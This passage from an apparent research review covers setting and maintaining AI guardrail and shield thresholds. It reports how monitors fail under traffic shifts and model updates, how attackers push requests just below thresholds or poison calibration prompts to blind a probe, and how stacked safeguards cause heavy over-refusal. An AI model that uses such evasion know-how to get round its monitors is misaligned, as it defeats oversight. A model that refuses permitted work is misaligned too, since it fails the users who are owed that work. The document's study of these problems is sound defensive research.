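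ConformalGuard does not guarantee how many dangerous emails it catches, and the monitor of Kim and colleagues does not guarantee how many harmless pours it allows. Calibrating on unsafe examples protects the people an unsafe action would harm, while calibrating on safe examples protects the people whose harmless requests the system might block. Statistical methods cannot determine which group should receive the guarantee.

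A designer can provide both guarantees by using two thresholds and having a person decide every case that scores between them. How practical this is depends on the score. In the rice test, the camera-only monitor could allow only 18 percent of harmless pours while meeting the guarantee about spills. Also guaranteeing that it blocked no more than 5 percent of harmless pours would have left at least 77 percent of them for a person to decide. With the touch sensor, that share would have been about 35 percent.

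## Where should a moderation threshold be set?

Conformal methods can hold an error rate to a chosen level, but the operator still has to choose the level. Operators constantly face this choice with *moderation classifiers*, the usual guardrails around chatbots. A moderation classifier scores a request or a draft answer, giving higher scores to text that seems more harmful. The guardrail blocks any text whose score reaches a threshold, which is the only number left to adjust after training. It has no model of what happens after an answer, so it cannot work backwards from bad outcomes as a shield does.

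Three rates describe how well such a guardrail works:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that it blocks.
- *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that are harmful.

A lower threshold blocks everything a higher one does and possibly more, so lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall or the false positive rate.

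### When harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It catches 99 of the harmful requests and blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only one blocked request in 102 is harmful. The same classifier looks much better where harm is common:

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
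|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Many test sets resemble the last row because they contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Precision on such a test is therefore a poor estimate of precision in use.

A classifier's score overstates the probability of harm when harm is rarer in practice than in the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to correct a probability when the proportion of positive cases changes. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a 99 percent probability of harm, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in practice, the correction divides those odds by 9,999, and the probability falls to about 1 percent. The correction assumes that only the proportion has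 changed, and that harmful requests still look like the ones in training.

### Pricing the two errors

If a wrongful block and a missed harm each have a known cost, a simple rule gives the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, F the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and allowing has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

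p > F / (F + M).

If allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the guardrail should block any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful, even one that is 98 percent likely to be harmless. Elkan gives a more general version of this rule that also counts the harms and benefits of correct decisions.

If mistakes are worse in some cases than in others, a single threshold is wrong for most cases. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 percent. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should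 have a lower threshold for refusing questions about weapons than for refusing requests for rude jokes.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the rule to a filter that looks for malicious documents among those a language model retrieves. It leaves the ratio M/F to whoever governs the system and illustrates it with values of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which correspond to thresholds of 50, 17, 9 and 5 percent. It also weighs a third option, referring the document to a reviewer. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, and a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrongful block. If the reviewer is always right, the filter should allow documents below 1 percent, block those above 80 percent and refer the rest. The referral range is wide because a referral is much less bad than either mistake.

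### Fixing a ceiling on one error

Operators often skip the prices and set a ceiling on one error instead, then make the other as small as possible. The two approaches can be compared on a classifier with three possible thresholds and the earlier million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
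| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 30 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a wrongful block. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, so a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad. An operator who considers a miss 200 times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore choose the middle threshold. The low threshold would look acceptable to that operator if judged by its average of about 101 wrongful blocks per harmful request caught, because the average includes harmful requests that the middle threshold already catches.

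A ceiling of 0.1 percent on false positives also selects the middle threshold. The two approaches can select different thresholds when the traffic changes. If harmful requests become ten times as common, moving to the low threshold is worthwhile once a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false positive, so the operator with a ratio of 200 should now switch to it. The ceiling would still select the middle threshold.

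A ceiling on the share of harmless prompts blocked is easier to apply, however. The operator doesn't have to assign a numerical weight to harm or estimate how common it is, and can set the threshold using only harmless prompts, which are plentiful. The conformal methods in the previous section account for the limited size of the sample. A ceiling on missed harm requires examples of harmful requests, which are scarcer and go out of date as attackers change their methods.

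*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two other ways to choose a threshold. One maximises the Youden index, the sum of recall and the share of harmless requests allowed. This gives a percentage point of either error the same weight, which amounts to treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful block when one request in 10,000 is harmful. It selects the low threshold in the table. The other method sets a pessimistic threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. It misses none of the known examples, but a single oddly worded one can lower the threshold for everybody.

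### Is expected cost enough?

A supervisor that follows the cost rule does not need a separate category for actions whose safety is uncertain. A robust shield blocks action C, from the section on uncertain models, because its harm rate is between 0.5 and 3 percent and could exceed the limit of 1 percent. A Bayesian, who describes every uncertainty with probabilities, would average over the possible rates. If the average is 1.2 percent, C has the same expected cost as an action known to cause harm 1.2 percent of the time, so the supervisor should treat the two alike, without using the pessimistic or optimistic safe sets.

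The width of the range still matters if the supervisor can learn more. With a threshold of 2 percent, the supervisor would allow both actions, but tests might show that C's true rate is 3 percent, in which case it would block C. Tests could not change the decision about the other action. A Bayesian can account for this too, since running a test is an action with benefits and drawbacks.

The argument depends on trustworthy probabilities, which many classifiers do not provide. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guardrail that outputs only a label with one that reasons in text first. The label-only guardrail's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced this to 1.5. The reasoning guardrail's scores were almost exactly zero or one 99.8 percent of the time, which left hardly any room to tune a threshold.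 It kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1 percent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar problem with the reasoning guardrail gpt-oss-safeguard. The threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts was within a hundred-millionth of the maximum score, and between 17 and 25 percent of verdicts changed from one run to the next.

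Even after rescaling, the guardrail's average error of 1.5 points is larger than the 1 percent threshold that a severe harm can call for. When a classifier's probabilities are too extreme but its ranking is sound, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment. The operator then relies on measured error rates instead of the stated probabilities.

Irreversible harm poses a different problem for the rule. An operator can give it a very high weight, but if a miss is a million times as bad as a wrongful block, the guardrail should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Confirming a rate that low takes about three million examples without harm, as the earlier table of trials showed. The decision would then rest on guesses about both the weight and a tiny probability. Operators also normally correct a badly set threshold after observing its mistakes,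 which is too late if the first mistake is irreversible. A Bayesian can reply that the calculation should include the lost chance to learn. That is right in principle, but someone still has to estimate the size of that loss.

Attackers adapt to refusals, as the agents in the previous section did, so harmful requests collect just below the threshold. A score there then indicates more danger than it did in the calibration data. Elkan's correction does not cover this, since it assumes that harmful requests themselves stay the same. A Bayesian could model the attackers too, but would need to know how hard it is for them to reword a request successfully, and a fixed set of test prompts cannot show that.

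These objections concern the inputs to the cost rule more than the rule itself. The rule works well for problems like card fraud, where the bank sees millions of outcomes and knows what each one cost. For rare and catastrophic misuse, where nobody has such data, a ceiling on a measured error rate is easier to check, although choosing the ceiling still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

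### When the traffic changes

A measured error rate applies only to prompts like those used to measure it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a guardrail built on Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. They used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, and placed the guardrail in front of a small language model. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of harmful prompts answered fell from 73.2 to 2.4 percent, while false refusals rose from 1.2 to 10.8 percent. ("Answered" means that the model did not refuse. In a sample of 40 answers that the unprotected model gave to harmful prompts, six were in fact safe.)

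They then chose a threshold on 60 percent of the prompts so that it refused at most 10 percent of the harmless ones. On the remaining prompts, it refused 14 of about 100 harmless ones, and chance could explain the whole excess. But an operator who tunes a threshold on 150 harmless prompts could also exceed the intended limit by chance.

Measured recall also depends on which harmful prompts are used in the test. At the 0.5 threshold, the system answered 0.4 percent of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, but 7.5 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest, which are harder to recognise. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would have overestimated the guardrail's recall on prompts like those in XSTest.

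In a larger comparison, Karne set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of harmless prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a difference that chance cannot explain. When Karne instead set the thresholds to flag 1 percent of the LMSYS prompts, they flagged only 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the WildChat ones but missed more harmful requests. In one set of 344 harmful requests, a monitor called WildGuard missed 258, compared with 177 under the WildChat threshold.

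The two collections differ in ways unrelated to harm. English prompts make up 46 percent of the WildChat sample and 79 percent of the LMSYS one, and more than a quarter of the LMSYS prompts contain markers in place of personal details. The shift can also go the other way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three versions with thresholds set for a refusal rate of 0.1 percent on WildChat refused 0.036 to 0.073 percent of Anthropic's own traffic.

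The false positive rate at a fixed threshold can also change while the prompts stay the same. Some guardrails are *probes*, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the language model they protect, so an update to that model changes their scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and left them unchanged through 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

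The usual quality check, AUROC, would not have detected this. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

A simple remedy is to score harmless prompts again with the updated model and reset the threshold. In the nine comparisons of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The harmless prompts stored for this purpose need protection from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1 percent target, about ten score above the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that score very high, the reset threshold rises to their level. In tests of this attack,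 the probe caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

### Adding more safeguards

Operators often put several safeguards around one model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If any of them can block a request, their false positives add up. Seven independent filters that each blocked 1 percent of harmless requests would together block 6.8 percent.

The real figure can be far higher. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old language model. The safeguards were a guardrail model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that queries the model with several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The probes and filters had thresholds that blocked 1 percent of a set of general instructions. The table gives false refusals on 100 harmless prompts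 written to resemble harmful ones and on 400 similar prompts from the OR-Bench collection.

| Setup | 100 matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard, each tested singly | 60% | 90% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

Part of the increase comes from thresholds that did not transfer from the prompts they were set on. One of the probes, set to block 1 percent of general instructions, raised refusals on the matched prompts from 8 to 26 percent. The safeguards also interacted, because some of them change the prompt or instructions that the model and the later safeguards receive. Of the 100 matched prompts, the complete stack refused 23 that no single safeguard had led the model to refuse. Five of the seven safeguards did not measurably reduce the success of attacks, which means that much of this refusal had no measurable benefit.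 Both prompt sets are deliberately difficult, and the rates on ordinary traffic would be lower.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari found a smaller version of the same problem when they added a second check, in which Jev also scored the model's answers to prompts with middling scores and could block them. This reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5 to 5.6 percent but raised false refusals from 1.6 to 4.0 percent. With a single check and its threshold moved to 0.765, false refusals were also 4.0 percent, but only 4.6 percent of harmful prompts were answered. Tuning all the thresholds of the two-check system together lowered its share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9 percent, but on prompts held back from tuning, the second check brought no benefit.

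In a layered moderation system, the first layer can have a low threshold and high recall without causing many refusals if it cannot refuse anything by itself. In Anthropic's system, a probe that takes little compute monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the conversation is flagged. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, but the system as a whole flagged only 0.05 percent.

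If the second stage is a person, the published error rates depend on how the researchers count referrals. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for agents that use outside tools. For the same run, one way of counting gave a false positive rate of 11.70 percent and recall of 94.77 percent, while the other gave a false positive rate of 1.51 percent and recall of 0.80 percent. Neither pair of figures shows that the defence sent 68.5 percent of all traffic to a reviewer, so an operator comparing guardrails also needs the referral rate.

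### The least restrictive threshold

For a single classifier, "least restrictive" has a clear meaning because a higher threshold allows everything a lower one allows. Any two thresholds can therefore be compared, unlike some of the rules in earlier sections. Among the thresholds that reach a required recall, the highest is the least restrictive and has the lowest false positive rate. If the scores rank requests by their true probability of harm, no other rule using the same information can reach the same recall while blocking fewer harmless requests on average, because it would have to block some lower-scoring requests in place of higher-scoring ones.

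This answer holds for one classifier and one population of requests. Another classifier may have a lower false positive rate at the same recall, and the evidence suggests that many systems have room for such an improvement. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight language models on four sets of prompts, and used two of the same models to judge more than seven million answers. They measured the models' own refusals, without a separate guardrail. Across the 21 models, refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Five of the models show how far apart they were on OR-Bench:

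| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that produced unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata was worse than Qwen on both measures, so its many refusals did not make it safer than Qwen. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, and the two judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Within a single system there is still a trade-off, since moving Jev's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

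In Anthropic's figures, both errors fall as the classifier improves. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and the amount of computation is relative to the first system.

| System | Vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
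| One check on the whole exchange | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage check on the exchange | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities in the four systems, so the differences in robustness are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues measured the last refusal rate in December 2025, in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It was 500 requests per million, compared with 3,800 for a system that Anthropic described earlier in 2025. These figures count everything flagged, harmful or not, so the last system's false positive rate over all traffic must be about 0.05 percent or less. It could be much higher for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

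The improvement from the first row to the second came from letting the classifier read the request as well as the answer. One type of attack tells the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so the answer looks harmless on its own. A classifier that also reads the request can recognise the code. Considering both can also reduce wrongful refusals. Li and Zhan (2026) point out in *Safe Responses Matter* that a model often responds to a risky request with a harmless refusal or warning. For models that handle both images and text, they trained a guardrail to predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer will be harmful. It wrongly refused far fewer requests than guardrails that judge the request alone, with about the same level of safety.

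Some mistakes cannot be avoided at any threshold without better information. Jev gave "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" a score of 0.88 and "How do I snipe a local politician?" a score of 0.47, so every threshold that allows the first question also allows the second. Checking the answers did not help. Jev scored them without the questions, and the judo answer again scored higher, at 0.80 against 0.31.

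## Can learning make the rule less restrictive, and at what risk?

A supervisor can sometimes relax a cautious rule by collecting more information. But the rule blocks any action whose safety is uncertain until there is evidence that it is safe, and the most direct evidence comes from trying the action.

*Safe exploration* partly avoids this problem. The agent tries only actions it has already certified as safe, and it prefers those whose results are also evidence about similar actions not yet certified.

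### Expanding a safe set

The agent starts from a *safe seed*, a small set of states the designer already knows to be safe. It also relies on safety changing gradually from state to state. Let g(x) measure how safe state x is, and suppose the agent must stay where g(x) ≥ h. The usual assumption is that g changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a *Lipschitz constant*.

Measurements are noisy, so the agent keeps a confidence interval for each state, with a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x). It certifies a new state y if some state x that it has already certified satisfies

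l(x) − L · d(x, y) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It certifies every state that passes this test.
2. It looks for *expanders*, which are certified states where a good result could certify a new state. For these, the test would pass with u(x) in place of l(x).
3. It goes to the expander with the widest interval and takes a measurement.
4. It updates the intervals and starts again, unless every expander's interval is already narrower than a chosen tolerance ε.

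The lower bounds determine where the agent may go, and the upper bounds determine where going could be useful.

For example, a vehicle drives out from the shore of a frozen lake and can drill to measure the ice beneath it. It needs ice at least 10 cm thick. The true thickness, which the driver does not know, is 16 cm at the shore. It falls by 0.5 cm per metre to 8 cm at a distance of 16 metres, then rises again at the same rate. The ice is therefore too thin between 12 and 20 metres and safe on either side. The driver knows only that the thickness changes by at most 1 cm per metre, so L = 1. If the measurements are exact, exploration goes like this:

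| Drilling at | Thickness | Margin above 10 cm | Certified as far as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 16 cm | 6 cm | 6 m |
| 6 m | 13 cm | 3 cm | 9 m |
| 9 m | 11.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 10.5 m |
| 10.5 m | 10.75 cm | 0.75 cm | 11.25 m |

Each measurement halves the remaining distance to the 12-metre mark, so the vehicle can get as close as the driver likes but never pass it. If the lower bound is always 0.5 cm below the true thickness, the certified stretch approaches 11 metres instead.

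The vehicle can never certify the thick ice beyond 20 metres. A measurement that certified the ice at 25 metres would also certify all the ice in between, which is closer to the measurement, and a valid L rules this out because some of that ice is unsafe. All the vehicle's drilling establishes only that the ice at 25 metres is between 0 and 23 cm thick.

### The largest safely reachable set

Researchers therefore usually judge an exploring agent against the *largest safely reachable set* rather than the true safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) describes this benchmark. The set starts as the seed and grows to include every state that the agent could certify if it knew g on the seed to within ε. The same step is then applied to the enlarged set, and so on until nothing more can be added. On the lake, the final set is the first 12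 metres if ε is zero and the first 11 if ε is 0.5 cm.

An agent that explores this whole set has done as well as it can without trying actions that might be unsafe. But the set depends on the seed, the tolerance and L, so exploration can find the least restrictive rule only relative to where it started. For example, a vehicle that set out from the opposite shore would certify the ice beyond 20 metres as safe and never reach the first 12 metres.

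### Getting there and back

Most of this work descends from SafeOpt, which chooses settings for a machine and can try any certified setting next. A robot has to travel between states, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds two requirements. The robot must be able to reach a new state from the states it has already certified, and to return to them through certified states.

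They prove that, with a chosen probability, their algorithm never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it also certifies every state safely reachable with tolerance ε and no state outside the set reachable with perfect measurements. On the lake, the certified stretch would end between 11 and 12 metres.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover, using elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the area included a crater that it could enter but not leave. The algorithm explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements without attempting an unsafe slope. The rover soon got stuck when the algorithm ignored the need to return. Random exploration and a version that ignored the safety limit each attempted an unsafe slope. A version without expanders was safe but covered only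 a small part of the area.

In the rover test, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so they limited the risk of each step rather than the risk of the whole run. They also had to tune the terrain model. The test is therefore better evidence for the return requirement and the use of expanders than for the guarantee.

### When the agent must also learn how it moves

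The destination of each of the rover's moves was known, and only the terrain was uncertain. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe exploration to environments where the same action can have different results. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) considers a system whose response to its controls is unknown, such as a racing car or a drone in turbulent air.

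Their agent keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data. A policy belongs to the pessimistic set if, under every one of these models, it obeys all the constraints and ends in a region already known to be safe. It belongs to the optimistic set if it does so, with a margin of ε, under at least one model. The agent follows only policies in the pessimistic set, and it picks one that at least one of the models predicts will lead to a poorly understood state. It learns something either way, because it either reaches that state and gets a useful measurement or finds that the prediction was wrong.

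With a chosen probability, the agent stays safe throughout and finishes exploring after a finite number of rounds. A second version of the algorithm stops earlier. It compares the reward guaranteed by the best pessimistic policy with the highest reward possible under any optimistic policy. If these are 95 and 100, the agent may stop with many actions still undecided, because leaving them blocked forgoes at most 5 in reward. The benchmark again includes only safe policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies.

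Checking every plausible model is usually impossible, so Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require safety under a finite sample of them. They prove that, under regularity conditions, learning is safe with high probability and a bounded amount of data is enough to find a near-optimal policy. They also tested the method on real robots. Yang and colleagues' method alternates between learning a model and enlarging the safe region, because a larger region gives the agent more places to collect data.

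Computing time is another obstacle. Most of these methods use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts values and their uncertainty from nearby measurements. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ, and the time to update this average doesn't depend on the amount of data. On a map of Martian terrain, exploration with this method took 0.79 seconds. It took 10.73 seconds with the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), which explores first and then maximises reward within the certified region. The faster method had no violations and the older one had one, too small a difference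 to show that either is safer.

However, the average includes neighbours whose true values may differ by up to Lλ, and more data cannot remove this error. The faster method also needs more steps to explore, so it suits a robot with a weak processor better than one for which each measurement is slow or risky.

### Adapting a shield during training

A shield can also change as the supervisor learns an MDP's transition probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues rebuild their shield every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience. The shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the estimated risk of harm over the next 100 steps within 5 percent. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Unlike safe exploration, this method lets the agent take some unchecked risks, because in 5 percent of steps the agent picks at random from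 all available actions, including blocked ones.

They tested it on five small problems, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most of the problems, the robust version of the shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield built from the true model. The table shows the trained agent's results in the *gravity* task, where it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

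| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, standard settings | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, looks 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, looks 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, updated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |

The standard adaptive shield was about as safe as the shield built from the true model, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. A shorter lookahead made the shield more permissive only because it left out later dangers. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of harm along its 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, while no episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of 100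 steps or more.

More frequent updates lowered the reward in the gravity task. Before the first update, every action looks dangerous, so the shield relies on its fallback, which probably allows many actions because they all look about equally bad. Waiting longer to update would then give the agent more varied experience. In a task with sinkholes, however, frequent updates raised the reward, so no update schedule is best in general.

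An optimistic shield treats almost every action as safe at first and blocks an action only when experience shows it is dangerous. Contrary to expectation, a robust shield did not always produce safer policies in an aircraft task. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The robust shield then kept the agent on this route because less familiar routes had worse upper bounds, even if they were actually safer. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. This is the reverse of safe exploration, and it makes sense only where early failures do little harm.

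### Blocked actions produce no evidence

The aircraft result illustrates a general problem, which is that a shield can keep blocking a safe action because the agent has never tried it. Suppose route A causes harm 4 percent of the time and route B never does, but the agent has taken A 1,000 times, with 40 harmful outcomes, and has never taken B. The 95 percent interval for A runs from about 2.9 to 5.4 percent, and the interval for B from 0 to 100. If the limit is 5 percent, neither route qualifies, so a robust shield falls back on A, whose upper bound is lower. After 10,000 trips and 400 harmful outcomes, the upper bound for A is 4.4 percent and A qualifies. Route B is still blocked, although 100 harmless trips would have brought its upper bound down to 3.6 percent.

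When a shield wrongly allows an action, the resulting harm reveals the mistake, but a wrongly blocked action is never taken, so nothing happens that could reveal the error. Excessive caution therefore tends to last longer than excessive permissiveness, and its frequency cannot be estimated from the shield's own records.

This is why Brorholt and colleagues let their agent occasionally ignore the shield. When they restricted random exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new ones once the shield had found an acceptable route, so it missed better routes in two of the five tasks. But random trials are wasteful because they repeat actions already known to be dangerous as well as testing unknown ones. Brorholt and colleagues propose directing the trials toward states and actions that the agent has rarely explored.

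Safe exploration reduces the problem by using evidence from neighbouring states to judge whether a state is safe before anyone visits it. That judgement depends critically on the assumption about how neighbouring states are related.

### If the smoothness assumption is wrong

The thickness of the ice on the lake changes by 0.5 cm per metre. If the driver assumes a maximum rate of L = 0.4, the first measurement certifies the ice as far as 15 metres, where it is only 8.5 cm thick. Underestimating L by 20 percent therefore voids the guarantee at the first step. A very cautious value can keep the vehicle from moving at all. If it can stop only at marks one metre apart and the driver assumes L = 7, the ice at the first mark might be only 9 cm thick, so the vehicle stays on the shore.

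Methods based on Gaussian processes usually need an upper bound on a different measure of smoothness, the function's norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. A larger bound widens the confidence intervals. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that SafeOpt's guarantee of no violations holds only if this bound is correct, and that the bound is hard to set in practice. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a bound that is too low can easily lead to violations, and one that is far too high can leave the algorithm stuck.

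Researchers disagree about what to assume instead. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive the norm bound from what they typically know about a system, and proposes a method that uses a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. Bottero and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant a difficult tuning parameter and avoid it, but their guarantee depends on the norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves a safety guarantee for the result. It considers Lipschitz constants similarly hard to estimate.

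A Lipschitz constant at least has a physical meaning that an engineer can check, such as how sharply ice thickness can vary. Estimating it from the agent's own data is less reassuring, because those data come from the region already certified. For example, a vehicle that has drilled only in the first 11 metres has no data on a warm spring that abruptly thins the ice at 11.5 metres.

### Other sources of evidence

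An agent can sometimes reach a disconnected safe region if its trials are reversible. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) first learns which controllers keep a robot safe and from which states. The robot then tries an uncertified controller while a program monitors its movement. If the robot nears the edge of the states from which a known controller can rescue it, the program switches to that controller. If the trial ends without a switch, the new controller is safe and becomes a starting point for further exploration. Under suitable assumptions, this finds the best safe controller overall, and Baumann and colleagues demonstrated it on a real pendulum. The method works only when danger develops gradually enough for a rescue. A vehicle that has broken through the ice cannot back up, and an agent may be unable to recall a payment.

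Testers can try dangerous actions in a simulator without physical harm, and Baumann and colleagues note that a simulation can often supply the safe seed. But simulated trials only measure how often actions cause harm in the simulation. If the simulator leaves out the spring under the ice, even a million simulated crossings provide no evidence about that danger.

Logs can help if they predate the shield or come from people who worked without it, because they may include actions that it now blocks. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that collects records of an agent's behaviour, learns a model from them, builds a shield and repeats. However, records made under a shield contain mostly the actions it allowed. Human records can also mislead. If experienced drivers cross the thin stretch only on the coldest days, their accident-free record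 overstates how safe the crossing is on other days.

A person can also supervise trials of a blocked action and stop those that start to go wrong. Suppose testers run 299 trials, the number needed to establish a 1 percent limit if none causes harm, and the true harm rate is 3 percent. About nine trials would end in harm without supervision, but only about one would if the supervisor stopped nine in ten of them in time. Counting the stopped trials as harmless would make the action look safer than it is, while counting them all as harmful may make it look more dangerous, since some would have ended well. Supervision still leaves somebody exposed to the remaining harm, and it may not be the person who wanted the action allowed.

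## Who bears the cost of conservatism?

When an intervention rule blocks a safe request, the person who made the request loses time or has to use a worse tool. People who would have benefited from the work, such as patients waiting for a drug, also lose out, usually without knowing it. If the operator loosens the rule, the people whom an unsafe action could harm face more danger. The operator decides how to divide these losses and risks but bears only a small part of them.

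Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A guardrail that blocked all questions about those components would have hindered the scientists and, through them, many patients, but letting anybody ask might have helped a poisoner.

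### Why operators over-block

An operator that applies the cost rule for thresholds will normally use its own costs instead of everyone's. Suppose wrongly blocking a certain kind of request costs $50 in total, mostly to the user and the people the work would have helped. Letting a harmful one through does $200,000 of damage. The operator loses 50 cents of revenue in the first case, and $50,000 in legal costs and damage to its reputation in the second.

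| Whose costs count | Wrongful block | Missed harm | Block if the chance of harm exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $50 | $200,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Operator's, if blamed for harm | $0.50 | $50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Operator's, if blamed for harm and losing customers | $10 | $50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Operator's, if rarely blamed | $0.50 | $1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

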